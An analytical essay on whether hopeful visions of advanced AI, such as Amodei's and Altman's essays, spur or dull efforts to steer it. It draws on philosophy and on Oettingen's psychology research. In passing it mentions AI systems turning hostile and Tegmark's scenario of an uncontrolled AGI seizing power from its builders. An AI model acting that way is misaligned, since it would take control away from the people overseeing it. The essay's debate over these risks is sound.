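# Do Positive Visions of an AI Future Help or Hinder Steering It?

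## What is a positive vision of an AI future?

A positive vision of an AI future describes a world with advanced AI that is much better than the present one, and presents it as something to want or work for. Heads of AI companies, philosophers, research institutes and novelists write such visions, and they differ a good deal about what the better world contains. Their readers also disagree about whether describing a good future helps bring it about or only changes how people feel about a future that was coming anyway.

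### Two essays

The longer one is *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) by Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Amodei considers what could happen in the five to ten years after "powerful AI" arrives. By that he means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can do whatever a person can do through a computer, works alone on tasks for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies. He thought it could come as early as 2026.

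Amodei accepts that intelligence is not the only limit on progress in biology, because cells grow at their own speed, good data is scarce, and clinical trials take years. But he estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, drives more than half of all progress in the field. The same few researchers tend to make these discoveries, often much later than was possible. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, for example, but took another 25 years to turn it into a general gene editor. Amodei infers that a shortage of talent holds the rate down and that AI researchers could raise it at least tenfold, which would compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten. He expects this to bring treatments for nearly all natural infectious disease, cuts of 95% or more in cancer deaths, cures for most mental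 illness, and a human lifespan of about 150 years. His argument depends mostly on the tenfold figure, which he calls a guess.

He is less confident about how AI will change society than about what it will do for science. Economic growth of 20% a year in poor countries would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present income per head within a decade, but he calls this a "dream scenario". He sees no strong reason to think that AI will favour democracy or peace, and he says he has no clear answer to how people will earn a living once AI can do nearly all work. He is describing a world where everything goes right, and he does not know whether it is realistic.

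Sam Altman (2025), who runs OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published "The Gentle Singularity" eight months later. It is far shorter and gives firmer dates. Altman wrote that 2026 would probably bring systems that reach novel insights, and that 2027 might bring robots able to do tasks in the physical world. The forecast for 2026 held up. In January of that year, Amodei reported in *The Adolescence of Technology* that models had begun to make progress on unsolved mathematical problems. Altman expects intelligence and energy to become wildly abundant in the 2030s through feedback loops. AI speeds up AI research, the money AI earns pays for more data centres, and robots eventually build more robots and data centres, until intelligence costs little more than the electricity behind it. He expects whole classes of jobs to vanish, but the world to get richer so quickly that governments can consider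 policies they never could before. He also expects people to go on loving their families and swimming in lakes.

Altman attaches two conditions, good governance, which he mentions in a parenthesis, and a solution to the alignment problem, which means getting AI systems to act on what people really want over the long term. The second condition is a large one because OpenAI says its business is superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in every field.

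Altman's essay gives much more room to the benefits of AI than to the risks. According to Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026), nearly 600,000 people read it, and its central thesis seems to be that AI is all upside. That is a little unfair, because Altman mentions lost jobs and warns that a small misalignment multiplied by hundreds of millions of users could do great harm.

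For both men, the good future depends on avoiding catastrophic AI risk, the chance that AI causes society-wide harm or even human extinction. In the 2026 essay, Amodei sorts the dangers into five groups: AI systems that turn hostile, terrorists who use AI for destruction, a dictator or company that uses it to seize power, mass unemployment or extreme concentration of wealth, and the upheaval that very fast change could cause by itself. He describes his earlier essay as a dream and this one as the beginnings of a battle plan.

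### Predictions, promises, goals and paths

People use the word "vision" for goals, plans, predictions and promises, which differ in what would count against them. A prediction is wrong if the thing does not happen. A promise binds whoever makes it, and that person can break it. A goal cannot be false, but it may be out of reach or look worse on closer inspection. A plan fails if nobody can carry out its steps or if they lead somewhere else.

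Both essays contain all or nearly all of these:

| | Amodei (2024) | Altman (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years | Novel insights from AI in 2026, perhaps useful robots in 2027 |
| Promise | Hardly any; he says that AI companies must do their part for poor countries | AI that suits each person and that everyone finds easy to use |
| Goal | Growth of 20% a year in the developing world; fairer and freer democracies | Superintelligence that is cheap, widely available and not too concentrated |
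| Path | A coalition of democracies takes the lead in AI, then shares the benefits | Solve alignment first, then spread access |

The path a vision proposes is the part that bears on policy. Amodei's "entente strategy" would have democracies secure the supply chain for AI, deny rivals the chips they need, and use AI to gain military superiority. They would offer the benefits of AI to any country that backed the coalition, until even their adversaries were better off joining. This is a contentious foreign policy proposal, and a reader could easily accept it because the same essay promises a cure for cancer. Altman's path has a different weakness. Its first step is to solve alignment, but he doesn't explain how anyone would do that.

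Mixing the kinds also makes a vision hard to test. If cancer is still common ten years after powerful AI arrives, a defender of Amodei's prediction can reply that something went wrong, and that Amodei was only describing a world where everything goes right. Altman's forecasts for 2026 and 2027 are easier to prove wrong, which makes them more useful.

Some positive visions now describe how to reach a good future. *AI 2040* (Tremlett, 2026) introduces *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario from the team behind the earlier *AI 2027*. It gives the team's best guess at how humanity should handle the creation of superintelligence, rather than a forecast of what will happen. One reader replied that he had always struggled to see who such documents were for.

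### What the visions contain

Company leaders mostly list benefits such as cured diseases, better mental health, prosperity and excellent education. *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, from the research group Forethought, says that such lists fall far short of a complete positive vision. The lists leave open who would hold power afterwards and on what terms people would live with machines more capable than themselves.

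Other writers have tried to fill that gap. In 2026 one of them sorted the proposals for life after AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can do) into five rough clusters:

- AI makes everyone so rich, and makes bargaining so cheap, that cooperation pays better than conflict. This assumes that people care more about what they have than about having more than their rivals, and that defending is easier than attacking.
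- Communities live by different values, and a right to leave stops any one of them from imposing its own. Somebody has to enforce that right against very powerful actors, and nobody can leave the enforcer.
- Nobody yet knows enough to settle humanity's values for good, so society should aim for a halfway state from which a very good future stays within reach (some call it viatopia) and keep thinking. The trouble is that staying safe in the meantime may require the same irreversible decisions that the plan puts off.
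- Humanity strikes a deal with its AI successors and keeps a limited share of the universe. It is unclear what humans would have to bargain with.
- AI systems work out what people would want if they knew more and had reflected for longer. People would struggle to check the answer.

The clusters overlap, and a person can hold several of these visions at once. Abundance might supply the means for pluralism, and a halfway state could come before any of the others. Nearly all of them assume the cures and the cheap energy, so the essays by Amodei and Altman mostly describe common ground.

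Most of the proposals also describe a stable end state and skip the period before it, when AI is advancing fast, institutions are not ready and it is unsettled who will hold power. People's preferences among the proposals tend to follow from their fears. Someone who mainly fears that individuals will misuse AI to cause mass death will accept more concentrated power, while someone who fears permanent rule by a small group will want power spread widely and accept some disorder. An argument about which future to aim for is often an argument about which danger is greatest. The proposals come from a fairly narrow circle of AI safety researchers and analytic philosophers, with little from religious or non-Western thought.

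Cotton-Barratt and Ord's *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (2015) defines "existential hope", a common term in this literature, as the chance of something extremely good happening. Such an event is an existential "eucatastrophe", after which the future's expected value (the average value of possible futures, weighted by their probability) is much higher than before. An existential catastrophe is an event that destroys a large fraction of that expected value. To illustrate with invented numbers, if the future's expected value is 100 units today, an event that cuts it to 10 is a catastrophe, and one that raises it to 1,000 is a eucatastrophe.

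The bar for a eucatastrophe is high. In their account of existential hope, elteerkers and Skoglund give the origin of life as an example. They also report Cotton-Barratt's view that automating all the work needed to keep everyone in comfort would not clearly qualify, because its effect on the very long run is uncertain. By that standard, much of what Altman describes would not qualify either. One of the two writers runs the existential hope programme at the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes beneficial technology. The institute uses "existential hope" far more loosely, to mean a way of looking at the future that acknowledges the potential for positive change, and counts safe fusion energy as a possible eucatastrophe. The phrase was first the name of a probability, but for many who use it, it now means an outlook, which could become more optimistic even if the probability fell.

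### Steering, and two hypotheses about it

It helps to define steering narrowly, as changing which AI future comes about through laws, research, investment or public pressure. Changing how people feel about the future counts only if they then act on it. In the usual comparison to a ship, rowing gets everyone to the present destination sooner, while steering changes the destination. Using AI to cure a disease two years earlier is mostly rowing, whereas deciding who may control the most capable systems is steering.

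A positive vision might help people steer by letting them work back from the future they want to the decisions that would lead there. It might also motivate them, since Amodei thinks fear is not enough and people need something to rally around. It might help them coordinate, which is the Foresight Institute's stated purpose, if each knows that the others are aiming at the same thing. Or it might just reassure them. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Zvi Mowshowitz thanked Altman for publishing his views but accused him of trying to convince readers that everything will be fine, when by default it will not be.

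Lastly, a vision can lend legitimacy to whoever tells it. Even Faster, Please!, a newsletter friendly to rapid growth, cautioned in *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* that Altman is hardly a disinterested observer and meant to persuade as well as inform. A few months after his "gentle singularity" essay, Altman wrote that ten gigawatts of computing power might let AI cure cancer, or tutor every student on earth, and that since nobody wants to choose between the two, "let's go build". He wanted a factory that could produce a gigawatt of new AI infrastructure every week. If investors respond, his vision will have helped steer AI, because investment shapes which future arrives, but not necessarily towards the future he described.

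Two testable hypotheses follow. The mobilisation hypothesis is that people who encounter a positive vision do more to bring about the future it describes than similar people who have not encountered it. If they do no more than the others, the hypothesis is wrong for those people and that vision, even if they feel warmer about AI. The complacency hypothesis is that a positive vision reduces people's effort, or their attention to obstacles, because it makes the good outcome feel near or assured. It would be undermined if effort and attention stayed steady, or if effort fell for another reason, such as readers finding the vision unbelievable and losing interest.

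Amodei's remark about hope relies on the first hypothesis and Mowshowitz's complaint on the second, but neither man offers measurements. Both could be right, about different readers or even the same one. Someone might finish Altman's essay keener to work in AI but less worried about safety testing, which would mean more rowing and less steering. The effect of a vision also depends on what it is compared with, since it could do better than silence but worse than a frank warning.

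Evidence on either hypothesis comes in four grades. The weakest is a stated intention, such as a reader telling a survey that she would write to her representative about AI. Actual behaviour, such as writing the letter, is stronger evidence. A decision by an institution is stronger still, such as a law that requires safety tests or a company's choice to delay a release. The strongest evidence is an outcome, such as fewer serious accidents. An effect can disappear between any two of these grades. People forget to write the letters they planned, legislators ignore the ones they receive, and regulators sometimes enforce a good law badly.

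The stronger grades are also harder to attribute to a vision. A researcher can give Altman's "The Gentle Singularity" to a random half of a group, give the rest a neutral text, and record everyone's intentions within the hour. But researchers cannot randomly assign visions to parliaments, and laws have many causes, so evidence about institutions must come mostly from history and case studies. The essay's readership of 600,000 does not meet even the first grade, because the figure counts only people who saw the essay, and nobody asked them what they intended to do next.

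## Why do people disagree about offering one?

Nearly everyone in this debate wants a good future with AI, and most take the risk of catastrophe seriously. Amodei and Mowshowitz, for example, both accept that AI might kill everyone, but they disagree about how describing a good future affects the chance of reaching it. Each side has several arguments that depend on different facts, so a person could reasonably accept some and reject others.

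### The case for

Knowing what to avoid doesn't tell people what to aim for. Rudolf and Hinder, two writers on AI safety, argue in *Positive visions for AI* that humanity needs a target. They compare steering AI to running a nuclear power station, where the operators' job is to keep the reaction in the small set of states where it neither dies out nor explodes, not to ask whether uranium is good or bad.

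A target is useful only if it changes what people do now, and sometimes it would. Suppose engineers could prevent a hostile AI by permanently fixing today's human values in it. Someone who cared only about avoiding extinction would agree to this, but someone who hoped for moral progress would refuse, since a Roman engineer with the same power would have made slavery permanent. Most of today's safety measures, however, such as testing models for dangerous abilities before release, make sense for almost any target, so people can agree on them now and argue about the target later. How much a target helps therefore depends on how many of the decisions people must make about AI in the next few years are hard to reverse.

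Amodei argues for a positive vision because he thinks fear alone will not keep people motivated, but he begins *Machines of Loving Grace* by explaining why he had said so little about AI's benefits until then. He gives three reasons to do with how such talk affects speakers and audiences: an AI company that praises AI sounds like a propagandist, leaders who talk about the world after AGI can start to see themselves as prophets leading their people to salvation, and science-fiction talk puts most readers off. His other reason is the best reply to his own argument: market forces will deliver most of the benefits anyway, while the risks depend on what people do, so an hour spent on the risks changes more.

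He published the essay anyway. He thinks the risks are all that stand between humanity and a very good future, so hope for that future is meant to motivate people to work on the risks. This assumes that hope motivates people for longer than fear does, which isn't always true. Fear of crashes has kept aircraft inspectors at work for decades without any inspiring vision of aviation's future, although inspectors are also paid, unlike citizens who write to their representatives about AI.

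The prospect of shared benefits might also unite rivals, because the larger the benefits, the more a rival loses by staying out. Amodei compares the sharing of benefits in his "entente strategy" to Atoms for Peace, the 1950s programme through which the United States offered other countries civilian nuclear technology. He hopes for an "eternal 1991", in which democracies keep the upper hand they had when the Soviet Union collapsed.

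This works only if rivals care more about what they get than about who leads, and if they believe that the leader will go on sharing. Their trust would be hard to win, because the strategy also gives the coalition military superiority, so nobody could hold it to its promise. A contributor to *We're all in this together*, on the online forum LessWrong, objects more bluntly that people can cooperate to prevent extinction, since almost nobody gains from it, but not to build an AI that brings about utopia, because most people's utopias would be a hellscape for most other people. If so, a vivid picture of utopia mainly gives rivals something to fight over. The objection probably goes too far, since almost everyone would want a future without malaria, but people's visions do begin to conflict over who should govern.

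Hope may also bring in people and money. Some advocates of AI safety think that a field that promises only to prevent doom will struggle to hire, and that a frightened public will either stop paying attention or demand clumsy bans. But fear recruits people too. According to Rudolf and Hinder, Altman has said that he became interested in AI through Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on its dangers. They cite this as an example of how warnings can backfire, since Altman went on to lead a company that builds the technology Yudkowsky fears.

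Hopeful visions have the same problem if they lead people to build AI rather than make it safe. So even if hope attracts talent and public support, the argument still needs evidence about what the recruits work on and whether an enthusiastic public asks for safety rules or faster progress.

### The case against

Mowshowitz objects to the cheerfulness of Altman's "The Gentle Singularity", and he also thinks it comforts readers with statements that would be true of almost any future in which someone survives. Altman predicts that people will go on loving their families and swimming in lakes. Mowshowitz points out that people already did so in 1000 BCE, so the prediction amounts to saying that some humans will be alive. Altman also writes that people can adapt to almost anything. Mowshowitz replies that some changes are like decapitation, which nobody adapts to.

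Mowshowitz also thinks the two steps of Altman's plan, alignment and then wide access, conflict. An AI that serves what humanity collectively wants will sometimes have to refuse the person using it. Altman wants users to have a lot of freedom too, but does not say who decides when the AI should refuse. He leaves the limits to "society" and says the sooner that conversation starts the better, but avoids it himself. Altman ends by hoping that humanity will "scale smoothly, exponentially and uneventfully through superintelligence", which Mowshowitz takes as a request not to regulate OpenAI.

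Mowshowitz himself accepts part of the defence. He acknowledges that a chief executive who names the painful choices early will be attacked by everyone who stands to lose, before it is clear that anyone has to choose. He also grants that some people need to hear how good such a world could be. His complaint relies on the complacency hypothesis, which he takes for granted, and on the claim that the future is dangerous by default, which he defends at length. He needs the second claim because a calm public would do no harm if things were going to turn out well anyway.

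Amodei replies to critics of this kind that alarm fails too. In his 2026 essay he writes that in 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible voices on AI risk became the most prominent. They used language that reminded people of religion or science fiction and called for extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. He thinks this made a backlash inevitable, and that by 2025 politicians cared more about the opportunities of AI than its risks, even though the danger was closer.

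*On The Adolescence of Technology* (Mowshowitz, 2026) rejects that account. It blames the backlash mainly on a coordinated effort by people with money and power at stake, and on a public that took each year without disaster as proof that the warnings were wrong. Whether a hopeful message would have helped depends on who is right about the cause. Such a message might have softened a reaction against frightening language, but it would have done little against a lobbying campaign and could have given the lobbyists a slogan.

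A vision can also present a choice as inevitable. Altman began his essay with "the takeoff has started", and TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon* described AGI as now inevitable. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, argues in *The AGI Mythology* (2025) that such talk gives governments an excuse to do nothing, since if one company does not build AGI, another will. The promise of future benefits can also excuse present harms. The institute cites Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, who dismissed AI's damage to the climate by arguing that people would not coordinate to solve climate change anyway and AI had a better chance.

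The institute thinks warnings of extinction have the same effect, because they too make AI look all-powerful. Amodei's writing supports this, as his strongest claims of inevitability come in his essay on the risks. There he calls the idea of stopping AI "fundamentally untenable" and says the invention of the transistor probably made powerful AI inevitable. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT who wants limits on AI, describes a camp within AI safety that treats superintelligence as inevitable and concludes that its own side should build it first.

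A hopeful vision doesn't have to include this claim. Rudolf and Hinder criticise the "effective accelerationists", who want AI built as fast as possible, for telling people that they cannot stop the acceleration and might as well embrace it. The institute's point about excuses doesn't depend on its doubts that the technology would ever live up to the promises. Those doubts look much weaker now that AI models have begun to solve open problems in mathematics, but a technology that works makes the excuse more tempting.

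Amodei's claim of inevitability may also be true, in which case he is right to make it. He argues that the recipe for powerful AI is simple, that other companies would soon overtake any that stopped, and that nobody could make authoritarian governments stop. He thinks withholding chips could delay those governments by a few years at most. People who want firmer limits reply that governments have restrained nuclear weapons and the genetic engineering of humans. Settling this disagreement requires knowing whether countries can detect and stop forbidden AI projects in other countries, and experiments on the readers of essays can't show that.

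Tegmark (2024) argues in *The Hopium Wars* that positive visions speed up the race they describe. He criticizes Amodei's entente, which requires democracies to scale up AI quickly. If the United States races, he says, China will almost certainly race too, and both will cut corners on safety. AGI will then probably arrive before anyone knows how to control it, and an uncontrolled AGI will take power from its builders as well as their rivals. Tegmark calls this a suicide race rather than an arms race because both sides lose as soon as either one finishes.

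*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* argues that Amodei's hostility towards China helps create the danger he wants to avoid. It describes a "security dilemma", in which one country takes steps to defend itself, another sees them as aggression and responds in kind, and both end up in the conflict they feared.

Tegmark has a positive vision of his own, based on "tool AI", meaning AI that people can control and that helps them with specific goals. He thinks it could deliver most of what people now hope for from AI, including better medicine, safer roads and personal tutoring. Each country would set safety standards out of self-interest, as countries already do for drugs and aircraft. Companies could release AGI once they had shown with numbers that it was safe, much as jet engine makers must show a failure rate, now below 0.0001% per hour. He would be willing to wait another couple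 of decades for that if necessary.

Amodei replies that authoritarian countries would keep developing AI whatever the democracies did, and that a lead of a few years would let democracies build it more carefully. If he is right, his vision does not start the race. Tegmark's conclusion also depends on his judgement that controlling AGI is harder than building it. If control turned out to be easier, the race could have a winner. A commenter on Tegmark's essay suspected that the two sides really disagree about which disaster is more likely, with Amodei more worried about permanent authoritarian rule and his critics more worried about losing control of AI.

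### Bloch and Jonas

Two German philosophers had a version of this dispute long before modern AI. Ernst Bloch, a Marxist, argued for hope in *The Principle of Hope* (1954–1959). Hans Jonas answered him in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (German 1979, English 1984). Its German title, *Das Prinzip Verantwortung*, echoes Bloch's *Das Prinzip Hoffnung*, and Jonas spent much of the last chapter attacking Bloch's utopia.

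The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ernst Bloch* credits him with renewing interest in utopia. Bloch thought that the present contains real possibilities that nobody has yet brought about, and that people first sense them in daydreams, stories and wishes. According to Illuminations' *Ernst Bloch, Utopia and Ideology Critique*, the past holds some of them too, because what could once have happened may still happen. For Bloch, hope is how people notice these possibilities and start to act on them. He wrote that "thinking means venturing beyond". A medieval peasant who dreamed of a country without lords had never seen one, but such a country was possible, and people who never imagined it were unlikely to build it.

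Bloch distinguished wishful thinking, which ignores obstacles, from what he called concrete utopia, which starts from what present conditions make possible. He also insisted that hope can be disappointed, and that someone who rules this out has confidence instead. By that standard, Altman's essay is more confident than hopeful.

Bloch's argument depends on the idea that picturing a better world helps people recognise real possibilities, but in his own case it seems to have made him worse at recognising a tyranny. Hope for socialism led him to defend Stalin's show trials in the 1930s, and after the war he became East Germany's leading philosopher until the party's ideologists turned on him.

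Jonas began with technology. Berdinesen (2023), in an essay also called *The Imperative of Responsibility*, gives his basic thesis as the claim that the golden promises of modern technology have turned into a threat, and that the threat cannot be separated from the technology. His argument for giving the bad forecast more weight runs roughly as follows:

1. Modern technology can change the conditions of human life everywhere and permanently, which earlier technology could not.
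2. Nobody can predict its long-term effects with certainty, so people have to decide on the basis of uncertain forecasts, some good and some bad.
3. A large intervention can go wrong in many ways and right in only a few. Evolution takes small steps and can afford mistakes, but technology takes large ones and gathers momentum, which leaves little time to correct an error.
4. People may gamble with their own lives, and sometimes with the interests of others. Nobody may gamble with the existence of humanity, or with what makes life genuinely human, because humanity has a duty to continue.
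5. People can live without the greatest good but not with the greatest evil. So a leader may take enormous risks to prevent a supreme evil, but not to obtain an improvement.
6. Therefore, when the stakes are this high, a serious forecast of catastrophe should count for more than a forecast of bliss, even if the bliss is just as likely.

On this argument, the cures in Amodei's essay could never justify accepting a risk of extinction, however wonderful they were, because they are improvements.

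Jonas added that people recognise evil more readily than good, so imagining a loss teaches them what they value. He called this the "heuristics of fear". Because distant harms frighten nobody by themselves, he thought people had a duty to work up the appropriate fear. He also defended alarmists whose predictions fail. Claremont Review of Books' *Technology, Philosophy, and Faith* quotes his remark that "the prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming", which makes it unfair to mock a prophet because the disaster didn't happen. That is a reasonable defence of a warning that worked, but it applies equally to one that was wrong.

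The obvious objection is that inaction also does harm. Rudolf and Hinder point out that more than 50 million people a year die against their will, and they want medicine to end this as fast as possible. If AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, five million more people would die for each year of delay. Jonas could reply that these deaths, terrible as they are, are not as bad as extinction because humanity survives them.

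The reply is strong when the risk of extinction is substantial. But Jonas's rule gives almost no role to probability, so it would also forbid taking a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction. If we count only the eight billion people now alive, a risk of that size amounts to eight deaths on average. Jonas would want to count future generations too, which raises the figure enormously. But anyone who does that is already weighing probabilities against stakes, which his rule was meant to make unnecessary.

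The objection is stronger when inaction also threatens humanity. Advanced AI might help prevent an engineered pandemic, for example, so we can forecast doom whether or not we build it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that building superintelligence soon carries a 10% chance of ending humanity, and that waiting carries a 2% chance from other causes. A cautious person would wait because that risk is lower, and would build if the numbers were reversed. Jonas has a good argument against gambling humanity's existence for the sake of an improvement, but we can't use it to choose between two dangers such as those that worry Amodei and Tegmark.

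Fear can also give power to whoever promises safety. Jonas doubted that democracies could impose the sacrifices he thought necessary, and he considered whether a well-meaning tyranny might do better. Critics have called him an eco-authoritarian for this. On a more sympathetic reading, he meant those passages to frighten people into changing while they still have a choice. Amodei similarly worries that an overreaction to AI-driven terrorism could lead to an autocratic surveillance state.

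Jonas's rule covers how a government should weigh forecasts when it makes a decision, not what it should tell the public. A minister could apply it in cabinet while following Amodei in speeches. But Jonas also believed that people who deliberately imagine a distant disaster will come to fear it and act with more care, while Bloch expected people to act because they had imagined something they wanted. Psychologists can test both beliefs.

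## Does imagining success make a person try harder?

Much of the evidence comes from Gabriele Oettingen, a psychologist at New York University and the University of Hamburg. Since about 1990, she has studied what people do after they imagine a future they want. She finds that their effort depends on whether they expect that future or only enjoy picturing it.

### Expecting and fantasising

Oettingen and Mayer (2002), in *The Motivating Function of Thinking About the Future*, define an expectation as a judgement of how likely something is, and a fantasy as an image of the future that passes through the mind without such a judgement. They borrowed the distinction from the psychologist William James, who wrote that everyone knows "the difference between imagining a thing and believing in its existence". In this research, a positive fantasy is an enjoyable daydream about something a person wants,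 in which everything tends to go smoothly. It can be realistic or unrealistic, since an excellent student and a failing one can both fantasise about an A.

Expectations draw mostly on experience. Someone who has passed many exams expects to pass the next one and is usually right, so confidence predicts success partly because it reflects past success. Confidence also gives people a reason to work, since they think the work will probably pay off. Fantasies don't depend on a person's record. Oettingen thinks they do harm by letting people enjoy success before they have it, which removes some of the reason to work towards it, and by leaving out the obstacles, so people don't prepare for them.

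She limits this claim to things that are hard to get. If a piece of cake is within reach, picturing it makes a person more likely to take it. Oettingen and Reininger (2016) repeat this limit in a later review, writing that fantasies hurt effort at least when the way to the goal is challenging.

A positive vision of AI can encourage both expectations and fantasies. Altman's "The Gentle Singularity" forecasts abundance, which could raise a reader's expectations, and mentions few setbacks, which makes that future easy to fantasize about. If Oettingen is right, the expectations would increase effort and the fantasies would reduce it. But she measured people's expectations of their own success, and a reader of Altman's essay can expect abundance without expecting to help produce it.

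### The early studies

Oettingen and Wadden (1991), in *Expectation, Fantasy, and Weight Loss*, studied 25 obese women about to begin a year of weekly group treatment. Each woman said how likely she was to reach her goal weight. She then finished four short stories about herself and rated how positive and how negative her endings were. In one story, she has completed the programme and is waiting for a friend who hasn't seen her for a year.

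The women lost about 15 kg on average. Among the 20 who remained after a year, the more confident women had lost more weight, and those with rosier stories had lost less. The simple correlation between rosy stories and weight loss was −0.31, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no link. With so few women, a correlation that size could be chance, and the link became clear only once Oettingen and Wadden also took expectations and starting weight into account.

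Rosy fantasies were also associated with poor results only among women who doubted they would succeed. Confident women lost about as much weight whatever they imagined. Fantasies had no connection with how many sessions a woman attended, so Oettingen and Wadden suspected that the fantasies affected how women ate when tempted. Some women said they had used their gloomy fantasies to prepare for temptation. Oettingen and Wadden called the findings exploratory and asked for larger studies.

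Oettingen and Mayer then ran four studies of other goals. For the job-hunting study, they recruited 83 male students in Munich who were finishing their degrees and had no job offer yet. The men reported how often they had positive and negative daydreams about starting work, and 40 of them answered a second questionnaire two years later. The other studies covered 83 American students who had a crush on someone, followed for five months; 117 American students before a midterm exam, followed for six weeks; and older patients who were having a hip replaced. The table gives the correlation of each outcome with expectations and with positive fantasies, each adjusted for the other.

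| Goal | Outcome | Expectation | Positive fantasy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A job | Job offers | 0.41 | −0.39 |
| A job | Applications sent | −0.04 | −0.40 |
| A relationship | Relationship started | 0.55 | −0.23 |
| A better grade | Improvement in grade | 0.21 | −0.16 |
| A better grade | Study effort | 0.20 | −0.25 |
| A new hip | Movement in the joint | 0.27 | −0.43 |
| A new hip | Walking on stairs | 0.37 | −0.36 |

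The pattern is consistent, and the outcomes include real grades and job offers. But some of the links are weak, and a few depend on the adjustment. Without it, the correlation between fantasies and starting a relationship weakens from −0.23 to −0.10, and the correlation between fantasies and better grades weakens from −0.16 to −0.10. Neither is then statistically significant.

The job application results do not support the idea that confidence produces effort. Confident students got more offers and higher salaries but sent no more applications than the others. Oettingen and Mayer suggest that students with a strong record may need only a few well-chosen applications. If so, their expectations were accurate but did not make them work harder. In the exam study, more confident students studied only slightly more.

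None of these studies can show that fantasies cause failure. People who are already struggling may daydream for comfort, for example, and adjusting for how likely they say they are to succeed removes only part of that problem. Testing for a cause requires an experiment in which the researcher decides who fantasises.

### Four experiments on energy

In *Positive fantasies about idealized futures sap energy*, Kappes and Oettingen (2011) report four such experiments on American students. They measured energy, meaning how ready the body and mind are for effort, rather than effort itself. One measure was systolic blood pressure, the higher of the two numbers in a reading, which rises when the heart beats harder to prepare for a demanding task. The other was how excited, enthusiastic and active the students said they felt, on a scale from 1 to 5.

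In one experiment, 164 women spent three minutes imagining themselves in a beautiful pair of high-heeled shoes. For another three minutes, half of them imagined how good they looked and how much everyone admired them, while the other half questioned whether the shoes were really so wonderful. From a starting level of about 109, blood pressure fell by 1.7 points in the first group and rose by 0.2 in the other. The difference is small and only just statistically significant.

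Fifty students believed they would soon compete for a $200 essay prize. Some imagined winning it with everything going well, and the others imagined things going badly. The first group rated their energy at 2.18 on average, and the second at 2.75. The pleasant fantasy may have lowered energy, or the unpleasant one may have raised it.

Kappes and Oettingen asked 49 students either to imagine that everything in the coming week would go really well, or to write down their thoughts and daydreams about the week. Those who imagined a good week again felt less energetic, scoring 2.27 against 3.00. A week later, 40 of the students answered seven questions about how the week had gone, such as how often they had felt in control. The first group scored 5.74 out of 7 and the others 6.57.

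One of those seven questions asked whether the week had gone better or worse than they had imagined. Anyone who had just imagined a perfect week would be likely to answer "worse", however hard they had worked, so the measured gap in accomplishment is probably too large. The students' own writing is more informative. Of those not told to be positive, 95% mentioned a doubt or an obstacle, compared with 44% of the fantasisers. Ordinary thinking about the future includes obstacles, and being told to be positive made students leave many of them out.

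Eighty students who had gone at least four hours without food or drink ate dry, salty crackers. Half could then drink as much water as they liked, and the other half stayed thirsty. Each student read a short description of either getting an A in an exam or drinking a big glass of ice water, and imagined doing it. Among students who had drunk enough, blood pressure fell more when they imagined the A (7.1 points) than the water (1.6). Among thirsty students, it fell 4.5 points for the water and not at all for the A, though this difference could have been due to chance. People lost more energy, as measured by blood pressure, when they imagined meeting a more pressing need.

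This is most relevant to written visions, because the students read someone else's description of success instead of imagining their own. It also suggests that a vision could relax the readers who care most about what it describes. Someone with cancer in the family might respond more to the cures Amodei writes about than someone without, though nobody in these experiments read about anything so remote or so far outside their control.

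The experiments are reasonable evidence that a pleasant fantasy relaxes people for a few minutes, but much weaker evidence that it makes them achieve less. The samples were small, except in the high-heels experiment, and only the experiment on the coming week followed anyone past the session. Relaxation can even be useful. Kappes and Oettingen point out that therapists use images of success to calm anxious children and patients with eating disorders.

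In some older research, imagining an outcome made people more willing to do something easy, such as mailing a postage-paid card or accepting a free trial of cable television. A positive vision of AI might therefore help with signing a petition, which is also easy, but hinder the harder task of drafting a workable safety law.

Other research has found that imagination can help. *Imagery Interventions in Health Behavior*, a meta-analysis that pooled 26 studies in which people used mental images to improve their health, found small benefits on average. The content of the images may explain the difference. Oettingen and Mayer cite experiments in which students who rehearsed the steps towards an A did better than students who rehearsed the moment of getting one. Similarly, *Changing eating behaviour vs. losing weight* (2011) followed 126 overweight women through a six-week diet programme. Women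 who concentrated on how they ate lost more weight, while those who concentrated on the weight itself had less success.

Asking people to judge their chances may also change the effect of imagining success. In a 1981 experiment that Oettingen and Mayer describe, people who imagined doing well on a word puzzle solved fewer words than people who imagined failing. When participants first had to say how well they expected to do, the result reversed.

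### Mental contrasting

Since people will go on daydreaming, Oettingen looked for a way to make daydreams useful. Her fantasy realisation theory holds that a fantasy helps if the person imagines the desired future first and then, straight afterwards, what stands in its way at present. She calls this mental contrasting. Oettingen, Mayer and colleagues (2009), in *Mental Contrasting and Goal Commitment*, had students at the University of Hamburg do it as follows:

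1. Name the wish about other people that matters most to you now, such as keeping up a friendship, and rate how likely it is to come true.
2. List four good things about its coming true, and four things in the present that stand in the way.
3. Take one of the good things, imagine it as vividly as you can for at least two minutes, and write down what comes to mind.
4. Do the same with one of the obstacles.
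5. Repeat both steps with another good thing and another obstacle.

One woman who wanted to end a conflict with her partner wrote about harmony, joy and warmth. Another, whose obstacle was timidity, wrote that she got nervous and could not talk, and wondered whether she was a coward.

The order in which people think about the future and the present affects how hard they try. In *Future Thought and the Self-Regulation of Energization*, Sevincer and Oettingen (2015) describe three ways of thinking that don't have the same effect as imagining the future first and then turning to the present: imagining only the future (indulging), thinking only about the present (dwelling), and thinking about the present before the future (reverse contrasting). They argue that people see a fact about the present as an obstacle only if they already have in mind a future it could obstruct. People then consider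 whether they can overcome the obstacle, and their answer determines how hard they try.

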